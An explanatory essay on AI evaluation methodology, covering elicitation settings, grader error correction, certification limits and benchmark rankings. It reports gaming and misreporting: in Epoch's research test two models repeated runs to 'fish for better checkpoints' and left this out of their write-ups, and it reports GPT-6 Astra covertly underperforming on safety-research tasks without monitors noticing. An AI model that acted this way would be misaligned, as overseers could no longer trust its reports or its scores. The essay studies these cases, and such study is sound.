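*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation with a variant of the puzzle. The researchers asked models for only the first part of a ten-disk solution and labelled the disks in random order, so a memorised solution wouldn't work. Accuracy fell as the requested part grew longer, and the fall fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate.

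A constant error rate doesn't explain all the results. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. DeepSeek-R1 still failed at eight disks when they turned off random sampling, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Without sampling, a model gives much the same answer every time, so one mistake can spoil every attempt.

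People can reasonably disagree about whether such slips count as failures of reasoning. Someone who knows the method and still makes a mistake at move 40 understands the puzzle but can't be trusted to solve it by hand. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to measure how well models carry out steps by themselves, so they objected to letting models write programs. Writing a program is also a legitimate test, but it measures a different ability, and it shows less for the Tower of Hanoi than for an unfamiliar puzzle because Tower of Hanoi programs are common in training data.

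The original result still shows that several leading models of early 2025, working without tools, couldn't reliably write out a long Tower of Hanoi solution even when they had the method. The results for impossible river-crossing puzzles and for answers longer than the token budget are not valid. There was also no good evidence for a fundamental barrier, since later models got further.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many simple steps a model could carry out in a single reply. GPT-5 completed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested a system designed to eliminate errors in individual steps on a Tower of Hanoi problem of a million moves, about the number 20 disks require. The system's success is evidence about the whole system rather than about a model answering alone.

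In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%, and both solved every level of River Crossing. But every model failed the hardest level of some puzzles, and four of the six failed even the easiest Sudoku.

GPT-5 Pro passed only the easiest Sudoku, although it solved logic problems up to the sixth level of difficulty in the same study. This gap is a reason to check the set-up. The models had to return each grid as a string of 81 characters, and any departure from the required format counted as a failure. The token budget also stayed the same as the puzzles grew. Some of the failures may therefore have come from the format or the budget. All six models tested are also well behind the current ones, which have since solved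 research problems in mathematics.

### Settings that lowered a model's score

Dekoninck and colleagues, who run the mathematics platform MathArena, have published a list of their own elicitation mistakes. They caught most of the mistakes before publishing results, but some affected the public leaderboard for a time.

| Model | Problem | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | A limit of 20 tool calls per problem | Scored 25%, and 50% after the limit rose to 200 |
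| Gemini 3 Flash | The phrase "think step by step" in the prompt | Stopped reasoning too early |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A setting that the software described as outdated was off | Often ran out of tokens on hard problems |
| GPT-OSS | Some services ignored the requested level of reasoning effort | Always ran at medium effort |
| GLM | A server cut off requests after several minutes without output | Gave no answer to harder problems |
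| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rarely put its final answer in the required box | The grading program couldn't read many answers |

Every model had the same limit of 20 tool calls, so in one sense the comparison was fair. But the test measured whether a model could solve the problem within 20 calls, not whether it could solve it at all. The limit lowered the scores of models from the large companies less because they were better at staying within it when told about it, while the others often ran out of calls.

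The Claude problem was hard to notice because Dekoninck and colleagues' first check had reproduced the model's nearly perfect score on the AIME. The missing setting mattered only on harder problems, where the model needed more tokens. A set-up can work well on easy tasks and still lower a model's performance on the difficult ones that people most want to know about.

The team now tries to reproduce each developer's published scores before releasing its own, and investigates any large difference. It noticed the faults with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS this way. The method needs a reliable score to compare with, and for an unreleased model the developer's own result may be the only score available.

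A model can also fail because the question is flawed. When the team collected problems that the best models had failed, careful checking reduced a late list from 24 problems to 12. Choosing problems that models failed had also favored flawed ones, as in OpenAI's audits of coding tasks.

### Epoch's test of AI research

Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent a new training method is a good example of a negative result reported with its conditions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to improve on a strong existing method for training a model further after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

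For comparison, Epoch used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published it too recently for either model to have seen it. If $b$ is the score of the existing method, $h$ the score with SDPO and $m$ the score with the AI's method, then the AI achieved this share of the human gain:

$$\frac{m - b}{h - b}.$$

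Sol achieved 15%, while Fable 5's method failed to improve on the existing one. The 15% is based on comparing methods at similar running times and excludes gains outside the task. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its method slowed training considerably and seems to have copied earlier techniques.

Both models had made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best, which could make chance variation look like progress. Fable 5 described some of its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Without a careful review, both models would have wrongly passed the test.

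The result is good evidence that these two models couldn't match SDPO with this budget and set-up. It doesn't show how they would do with ten times the computing power, on other research problems, or with a person suggesting ideas. SDPO is also a demanding standard, because Epoch chose a project that had already succeeded. Many human projects fail, so a fair comparison with people would give several teams the same starting point and budget.

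By the time Epoch finished its report, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had come out. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention the source, though it had searched for "SDPO" in the code it was given.

A high score could no longer show that these models had invented anything, but the test could still measure how well they carried out a known idea. Both fell short of the original result, as did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. The evidence from the newer models is somewhat weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the task required a *new* method, so a model that recognised SDPO had a reason not to copy it in full.

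### When the model holds back

Better prompts and larger budgets may not help if the model does worse work than it could. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes underperformed without saying so. It completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks presented as research on improving capabilities. A tester who used only the safety version would have underestimated the model's ability by more than a third.

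GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no such gap. Astra's drop was associated with its ethical doubts about the work, which sometimes involved teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. It would also have shown the tester that the score didn't measure ability. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the underperformance, and it hasn't found the exact cause.

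The result shows that a task's description can change a model's score with no visible sign that the model is holding back, though it doesn't show that Astra recognised capability tests and deliberately failed them. One way to detect such an effect is to run matched versions of a task under different descriptions, provided that the model makes a full effort on at least one version.

### Claims that a dangerous capability is absent

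AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a serious cyberattack or automate AI research. If a company concludes that a model can't, it may release the model with fewer safeguards. Poor elicitation in these tests makes the model look safer than it is. On an ordinary benchmark, poor elicitation lowers the model's score by a few points, so the company has a reason to find the mistake. It has less reason to look when testing for a dangerous capability, because a low score is convenient.

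Critics of the companies' 2025 reports argued that outsiders couldn't tell how hard the testers had tried, and that the available evidence often pointed to weak effort. Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for its predecessor on some tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems. METR had already got 0.51 from the predecessor on the same tasks. Outside researchers also repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%.

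The number of attempts can matter just as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then about 0.72 after it counted several attempts per task. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts will usually fail a single try, but it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Someone with harmful aims could also try repeatedly, although they might not be able to tell which attempt had worked.

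The critics also complained that companies rarely explained how they got from a score to a conclusion. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on several biology tests, but OpenAI placed it below the "high" risk threshold without stating what result would have changed that classification. Better elicitation alone wouldn't fix this, because readers also need to know which score would count as dangerous.

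The companies have some good replies. Anthropic said that its RE-Bench scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, and differences in the set-up could account for part of the gap. It also argued that some of its cybersecurity tests measure skills a model would need for any serious attack. If a model clearly lacks one of these skills, the company doesn't have to test the whole attack. This is sound, but the finding that a model lacks a skill is itself a negative result that depends on how well the company elicited the skill. Companies can also reasonably withhold details that would help people misuse a model, although this makes their claims harder for outsiders to check.

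One compromise is to show the confidential material to an outside reviewer. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

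METR's reassurance therefore rests heavily on what the models can't do, so it depends on how well testers elicit the models' abilities and will probably weaken as models become more capable. The measurements are also becoming less certain. In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are "getting harder to measure".

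## Correcting a score for grader errors, and what finite tests can certify

A tester who knows how often a grader makes mistakes can work back from a model's pass rate to its true success rate. Let $p$ be the share of the model's outputs that are right, $a$ the share of right outputs that the grader accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. (The strength of the test is then $1-b$.) The pass rate is

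$$q = ap + b(1-p),$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q-b}{a-b}.$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. METR used a special case, with $a = 0.68$ and $b = 0$, when it corrected the maintainers' acceptance rates.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same grader can overstate the accuracy of weak models and understate that of strong ones. In its example, where $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$, a model that is right 20% of the time scores 42%, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The score is accurate only for a model that is right 75% of the time.

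If the grader treats two models differently, their scores can come out in the wrong order. Suppose it accepts 95% of right outputs from both models, but half of model A's wrong outputs and only a fifth of model B's:

| Out of 1,000 outputs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 800 | 780 |
| Right outputs accepted | 633 | 735 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 167 | 45 |
| Right outputs in total, after correction | 667 | 773 |

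Model A leads by two points on the benchmark, but its true success rate is about 67%, compared with 77% for model B.

### Why the grader's error rates differ between models

Stronger models tend to make mistakes that are harder to spot. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's answers without an answer key. On mathematics problems, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B, so $b$ rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern, which suggests that it wasn't just a judge favouring a model from its own family. Strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it, instead of contradicting themselves as weak models often did.

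The effect also appears with fixed test suites. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined programs that 17 models wrote for HumanEval's short Python exercises, using EvalPlus's larger test suite to decide which were wrong. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o.

In the invented example, the weaker model has the higher $b$, which goes against this trend. This could happen if model A's developer had trained it on similar tests, or if an LLM judge favoured its style. When the stronger model has the higher $b$ and $a$ is the same for both, the scores rank the models correctly as long as the grader accepts right outputs more often than wrong ones, but they can overstate or understate the stronger model's lead.

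The other error rate can differ as well. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a standard grader for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The grader looks for a number after the words "The answer is", so a model that phrases its answers differently has a lower $a$, even if it solves the problems just as well.

A tester therefore can't take $b$ from a general study of the grader. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that the measurement must use the tested model's own errors, because a grader can be excellent at catching random mistakes and still miss the ones this model tends to make.

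### More attempts don't remove false passes

A common way to get better results from a model is to let it try until the grader accepts an output. This works well if the grader never accepts a wrong output. Otherwise, extra attempts make it more likely that the grader accepts something, but they don't make the accepted output more likely to be right.

Suppose a model gets a hard item right on 5% of attempts, and the grader accepts every right output and 10% of wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of producing a right output that passes and a 9.5% chance (0.95 × 0.1) of producing a wrong output that passes. The first output to pass is therefore right only about 34% of the time (5/14.5).

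| Maximum attempts | Nothing passes | First pass is right | First pass is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 45.7% | 18.7% | 35.6% |
| 10 | 20.9% | 27.3% | 51.8% |
| 50 | under 0.1% | 34.5% | 65.5% |

Iyengar gives the general formula. With up to $N$ attempts, the chance of ending with a right output is

$$S_N = \frac{ap}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = ap + b(1-p).$$

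As $N$ grows, this approaches $ap/s$, the share of passing outputs that are right. For the item above, that share would reach 90% only if the grader accepted at most about 0.6% of wrong outputs.

The same problem affects benchmarks that count an item as solved if any of several attempts passes. If a model can never solve an item but the grader passes 10% of its wrong outputs, the model has a 65% chance of getting credit within ten independent attempts.

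Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python exercises. They collected at least 50 programs per exercise from each model, accepted those that passed the original tests, and checked these with EvalPlus's larger suites. Many weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their accepted programs were wrong.

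Stroebl and colleagues describe a higher false-positive rate for weaker models, while Iyengar finds a higher rate for stronger ones. The two studies use different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues' main comparison uses the share of *accepted* programs that are wrong, and Iyengar's uses the share of *wrong* programs that the tests accept ($b$). If $a = 1$, a weak model with $p = 0.1$ and $b = 0.05$ gets 31% of its passes from wrong programs. A strong model with $p = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$ has six times the $b$, but only about 3% of its passes are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that, for a fixed $b$, the share of wrong passes always rises as a model's ability falls.

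Extra attempts can also make things worse when a wrong output does damage. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. An attempt succeeds 87% of the time on an easy task and 13% of the time on a hard one. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. One rejection raises the chance that the task is hard from 42% to 83%, and a second raises it to 97%. A third attempt would then have about a 15% chance of producing a right program that passes and a 21% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, it's better to stop after two attempts.

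In the HumanEval results, when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models examined in detail. When the penalty was small, the best limit was much higher for some models. HumanEval consists of short exercises with human-written tests, so the exact limits don't carry over to other work.

### Stricter graders and extra judges

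Researchers have since asked whether a stricter grader, or several graders, can raise the ceiling. A stricter grader can lower the score when the agent has few attempts. Iyengar examined an agent that fixed 32.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on its first attempt. Submitting a patch only if an LLM judge gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct reduced this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. With more attempts, a strict threshold became worthwhile.

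If each attempt takes almost no resources, a tester can make the grader so strict that it rejects almost everything. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of imperfect graders in AI training, cites a theoretical result that the highest achievable accuracy then depends on how the grader behaves as its rate of false passes approaches zero. Testers can't predict this behaviour from measurements made with little computing power.

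Asking more judges helps only if their mistakes differ. Iyengar compared one randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine calls to a pool of eight LLM judges. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the vote accepted slightly more right answers (95.5% instead of 93.1%) but also more wrong ones (53.4% instead of 50.7%). A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so the vote mostly repeated mistakes the judges shared. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and about 7% more right ones. With 64 attempts per question, the vote raised the success rate by 4.8 points.

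The ceiling rises only if extra judges reduce the ratio $b/a$. A tester can check this on a small labelled sample before paying for more judges.

### Estimating the error rates

To estimate $a$ and $b$, a tester has a better grader, usually a human expert, regrade a random sample of the model's outputs. The estimate of $a$ is the share of truly right outputs that the original grader accepted, and the estimate of $b$ is the share of truly wrong outputs that it accepted.

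The sample has to include outputs that the original grader rejected. Most of the studies that regraded coding patches checked only the ones that had passed. Checking only those removes false passes from a score but can't find false fails, so the corrected score is a lower limit on the true success rate if the new grader is right.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows the method in use. An automatic judge decided which of 65,704 pairs in a study of peer reviews were similar. On a labelled sample, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly called 3 of 94 other pairs similar, so $a$ was about 0.87 and $b$ about 0.03. If the judge called 10% of pairs similar, the corrected figure would be about 8%.

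Because $a$ and $b$ are estimates, the corrected score is less certain than the raw one. If the pass rate comes from $n$ outputs, $a$ from $m_1$ right outputs and $b$ from $m_0$ wrong ones, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + p^2\,\dfrac{a(1-a)}{m_1} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{b(1-b)}{m_0}}{(a-b)^2}.$$

The terms in the numerator come from uncertainty in the pass rate, in $a$ and in $b$. Dividing by $(a-b)^2$ makes them all larger, especially when the grader can barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

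In the example of models A and B, suppose each pass rate comes from 1,000 outputs and an expert has regraded 100 right and 100 wrong outputs from each model. Model A's raw score of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points, but its corrected score of 67% has a margin of about 11. Model B's corrected lead is 10.7 points, with a margin of about 12.6, so the sample is too small to establish that B is better. With four times as many regraded outputs, the margin falls to about 8.5 points, which is smaller than the lead.

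Very small samples can give impossible corrected rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an LLM judge to check whether titles recommended by language models were in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the estimate of $b$ rested on only three labelled titles, so it could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

The better grader's mistakes also carry over into the correction. In the same study, the labelling form showed people the judge's verdict on the titles, which may have influenced their labels and made the judge look more accurate than it was.

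Another risk is that $a$ and $b$ vary with item difficulty. *Checking the Checkers* reports that judges working without an answer key rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. Zhou and colleagues found that such judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject a right answer when their own is wrong. Error rates measured on easy questions would therefore give a badly wrong correction on a hard benchmark.

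### Methods for LLM judges

An LLM judge can mark thousands of outputs cheaply, but correcting its scores requires labels from human experts. With those labels, the tester could instead report the share of outputs the experts marked right. For model A, 200 expert labels on randomly chosen outputs would give a margin of error of about 6.5 points, compared with 11 points from using 200 labels to correct the judge.

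Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than the human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs must be correct at least about 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where the model's true success rate is 50%. They tested seven judges against human votes on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough. On AlpacaEval, another test of how well models answer requests, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

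Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the two kinds of marking differently. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge's verdicts to adjust for the luck of the sample:

$$\hat{p} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\hat{q}_{\text{all}} - \hat{q}_{\text{sample}}).$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the share of the labelled sample that the experts marked right, and the two $\hat{q}$ terms are the judge's pass rates on the other outputs and on the labelled sample. Suppose experts mark 66% of the sample right, while the judge passes 78% of the sample and 80% of the other outputs. The sample seems slightly harder than average, so PPI adjusts the 66% upwards. The original version sets $\lambda$ to 1, which gives 68%. A refinement, PPI++, chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For a judge like model A's, $\lambda$ would be about 0.6 and the estimate about 67%, with a margin of about 6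 points.

If the judge is useless, PPI++ sets $\lambda$ near zero and relies almost entirely on the human labels, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by a number close to zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared the methods and found PPI++ more precise for right-or-wrong verdicts.

When the labelled outputs come from an earlier batch, the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid even if the share of right outputs has changed, as long as $a$ and $b$ haven't. PPI can be biased in that situation. If $a$ and $b$ also stay the same across models, measuring them once and reusing them would save a lot of labelling.

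Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go wrong. He used Mistral Large as the judge to compare Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The MMLU-Pro answer key supplied the true scores.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | – |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
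| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Gemma was better but had a much lower raw score than Qwen, and the shared correction made the error much larger. The difference $a-b$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge was especially bad at rejecting Gemma's wrong answers, which by itself would have raised Gemma's score. The reversal must therefore have come from the judge rejecting Gemma's right answers more often than Qwen's.

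PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overestimated the lead, and its interval did not contain the true value. Fiedler concludes that when $a-b$ is this low, testers should weaken their claims instead of looking for a better formula. Even on the mathematics questions, where $a-b$ was higher and didn't clearly differ between the models, the shared correction turned a near tie into an apparent 8.9-point lead for Qwen.

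### What a run without failures certifies

Even a perfect grader checks only the items in the test. Suppose a model passes all 500 items, drawn at random from the tasks it will face. If its true failure rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-f)^{500}$. That chance is 5% when $f$ is about 0.6%, so at 95% confidence the test rules out only failure rates above about 0.6%. At that rate, a model that handles 10,000 requests a day would fail about 60 times a day.

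If a model completes $n$ test items without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is roughly $3/n$. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses would therefore take about 30,000 items without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million would take about three million.

False passes weaken the result further. If the grader misses a share $b$ of failures, the limit becomes about $3/(n(1-b))$. With $b = 0.5$, 500 items with no recorded failures rule out only failure rates above about 1.2%. More items can make up for a known $b$, but only if the grader has some chance of catching each kind of failure that matters. For example, the faulty median function would pass on any number of odd-length lists.

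### Average performance and correctness on every case

Wu and colleagues, who supplied the formal definition of a capability, also proved results about what finite tests can certify. About 1,000 random items are enough to estimate a model's average success rate to within three percentage points at 95% confidence, whether there are a million possible items or infinitely many. This holds however the model works internally, as long as the model stays fixed during the test and the items are drawn at random from the distribution that the claim is about.

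A claim about several groups of users may need more test items than a claim about one group. One sample can cover all the groups if their tasks overlap, but if the tasks have nothing in common, the tester has to sample each group separately, and the number of items grows in proportion to the number of groups.

Suppose that 90% of one company's coding issues are small, while 90% of another's are large. A tester can use equal numbers of small and large issues and weight the results to match each company's mix. For the first company, each small issue counts 1.8 times and each large one 0.2 times. Wu and colleagues' bound on the number of items needed includes a factor for how uneven the weights are, which is 1.64 here. Adding companies with mixes between these two leaves that factor unchanged, and the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of companies. The tester has to know each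 company's mix in advance.

Passing a test on some cases does not show that a program is correct on every case. Suppose one program always adds correctly, and another does so except when the first number falls within a secret range. Unless the test includes a number from that range, the two programs give identical results, and no analysis of those results can tell them apart.

Wu and colleagues turn this into a theorem about programs that take $n$ bits of input and answer 0 or 1, where 1 stands for a failure. A tester who makes $T$ queries can't reliably estimate the number of failing inputs to within $M$ for every such program if

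$$T(2M+1) \le 2^{n-2}.$$

For 64-bit inputs, even two trillion queries can't reliably distinguish a perfect program from one that fails on two million inputs. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help. Knowing that the program is fairly small doesn't help either, because it takes very little code to check whether an input falls within a secret range and fail if it does.

The result assumes that the tester sees only the program's outputs, that possible inputs far outnumber queries, and that the program could have hidden errors of this kind. If any of these assumptions fails, certification may be possible. For example, a tester can try all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers on a program that always gives the same answer to the same question. Someone who can read a program's code may be able to prove it correct.

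Knowing enough about the program's structure can also help. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which report whether the number of 1s in certain positions of the input is odd or even. A function that checks the wrong positions gives the wrong answer on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests catch it more than 99.9% of the time. Nobody has shown that a language model's errors must be spread out this way. The theorem covers simple logic circuits, and Wu and colleagues expect, but haven't proved, that similar limits apply to neural networks.

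Two million failures among all 64-bit inputs would be about one in nine trillion, so someone using random inputs would almost never encounter one. Random tests can certify that failures are rare among random inputs. That is enough for many purposes, but not when someone can search for the failures and choose those inputs, as KataGo's opponents did.

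## When a new test changes the scores and when it changes the ranking

People use benchmarks both to judge what a model can do and to choose the best of several models. A new test can undermine one of these uses without affecting the other. If every model scores ten points lower on the new test, the old scores were too high but the old ranking was right. The table compares the seven cases by scores and by ranking.

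| Case | What changed | Same outputs? | Score | Order of models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tests for coding patches | Strictness | Yes | Fell | Changed among agents with close scores, much less across a wider field | One lost six points, but to a different audit |
| Repairs to unfair tests and wrong answer keys | Faults in the grader | Often new runs | Mostly rose | Sometimes changed | No gap to close, since the fault was in the test |
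| Review by maintainers | Target and judge | Yes | Fell | GPT-5 dropped from second of five to joint last | METR has not repeated the study |
| Written proofs instead of final answers | Target | In one study | Fell | Changed | The best models have closed the gap, others haven't |
| An opponent trained to beat KataGo | Target | No, new games | Fell | A novice beat the opponent that KataGo lost to | Defences helped, but new attacks beat them |
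| Other judges of Turing-test transcripts | Judge | Yes | Fell | ELIZA became the hardest to identify | Unclear, as the judges were newer than the models |
| Better prompts, settings and budgets | Conditions | No, new runs | Rose | Sometimes changed | Solved many of the puzzles that earlier models failed |

The ranking changed at least somewhat in every case, but this doesn't show how often a new test reorders models. A regrade that leaves the ranking unchanged attracts little attention, so well-known cases are more likely to involve a change.

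### The argument that rankings are sturdier

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who wrote a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults.

*On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models* explains why a faulty benchmark can still be useful. Researchers who compare two algorithms under controlled conditions need only the order, and a distortion that affects both alike doesn't change it. For example, suppose 5% of an answer key is wrong and models get no credit on those questions. A model that deserves 90% scores 85.5% and one that deserves 80% scores 76%, so both scores are too low but the better model still leads. Anyone who wants to know what a particular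 model can do needs the score itself to be right. The paper's simulations show that confusing these two uses can reverse a ranking, since distortions such as contamination may affect one model more than another.

Paul, in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, turns the distinction into a prediction. If a new test rewords the questions but keeps their structure, the ranking should survive. If it changes the structure of the task, scores should collapse. To test the first part, Paul used 264,761 paraphrased questions and found rank agreement above 0.9. He reports the agreement as τ, the usual symbol for Kendall's rank correlation. If $C$ pairs of models keep their order and $D$ pairs swap, then

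$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

A Kendall's tau of 0.9 means that 95% of pairs of models keep their order. With ten models there are 45 pairs, so at most two could have swapped.

This is good evidence that rankings don't depend much on wording. But paraphrasing is one of the mildest changes to a test, because it tests the same knowledge and uses the same answer key, so we can't infer much from this result about the effect of changing the judge or target. Paul also found that of two models with perfect scores, one was about 40 times as sensitive to paraphrasing as the other, so models that tie on the original questions can still differ in a real way.

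Paul cites two falls in score for the second part of the prediction. The first was from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, and the ranking stayed the same. Both benchmarks had many faulty tests, so the graders may account for some of that fall. The second was much larger, from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3.

### Checking the ARC-AGI collapse

ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks that the researcher François Chollet devised to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions.

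Paul's two figures come from different models. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports the 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a special reasoning mode. The 0.37% is Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, the highest launch score listed in eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*.

The scoring rule changed as well. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each completed level by dividing the human baseline's number of actions by the model's and squaring the result. A model that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 therefore scores 1%, not 10%. A model could score 0.37% by completing very few levels, or by completing all of them with about 16 times as many actions as the human.

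Squaring can also change the ranking. Suppose one model completes half the levels as efficiently as the human and fails the rest, while another completes every level at 60% of human efficiency. The second model leads 60% to 50% on average efficiency, but trails 36% to 50% when each level's efficiency is squared before averaging. The forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that scores are useful for roughly ranking models but make poor units for measuring progress, though with a scoring rule like this one, even the ranking depends on the units.

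A fairer check is to compare the same models on both versions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, lists both scores for these nine models from October and November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
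| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 61.8% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Muse Spark Open | 57.5% | 0.4% |

Inkling 2 Small and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash support Paul's point better than his own example does, because each is a single model that did well on the puzzles and very badly on the games. The top four models showed no such collapse. At launch, every leading model scored below 1%, but less than six months later a newer one scored 99.9%.

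Of the 36 pairs of models in the table, 32 have the same order on both tests, which gives a τ of about 0.78. All four swaps are among the bottom five models, where scores of a few percent may differ mostly by chance. The ranking changed little, but the gaps between models changed a lot, with GPT-6.2's lead over Inkling 2 Small growing from 14 points to 97.

### The same games with different software

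The scores at the top of that table depend heavily on the harness (also called the scaffold), which is the software around the model. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. A provider's adapter preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations.

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the scores on the standard harness:

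| Model | ARC Prize's table | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.0% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Astra's and Argon's higher scores come from adapters, and Fable's presumably does too. Astra leads Fable by about two points in the first column and trails it by about 11 in the second. Both columns use the same games and scoring rule.

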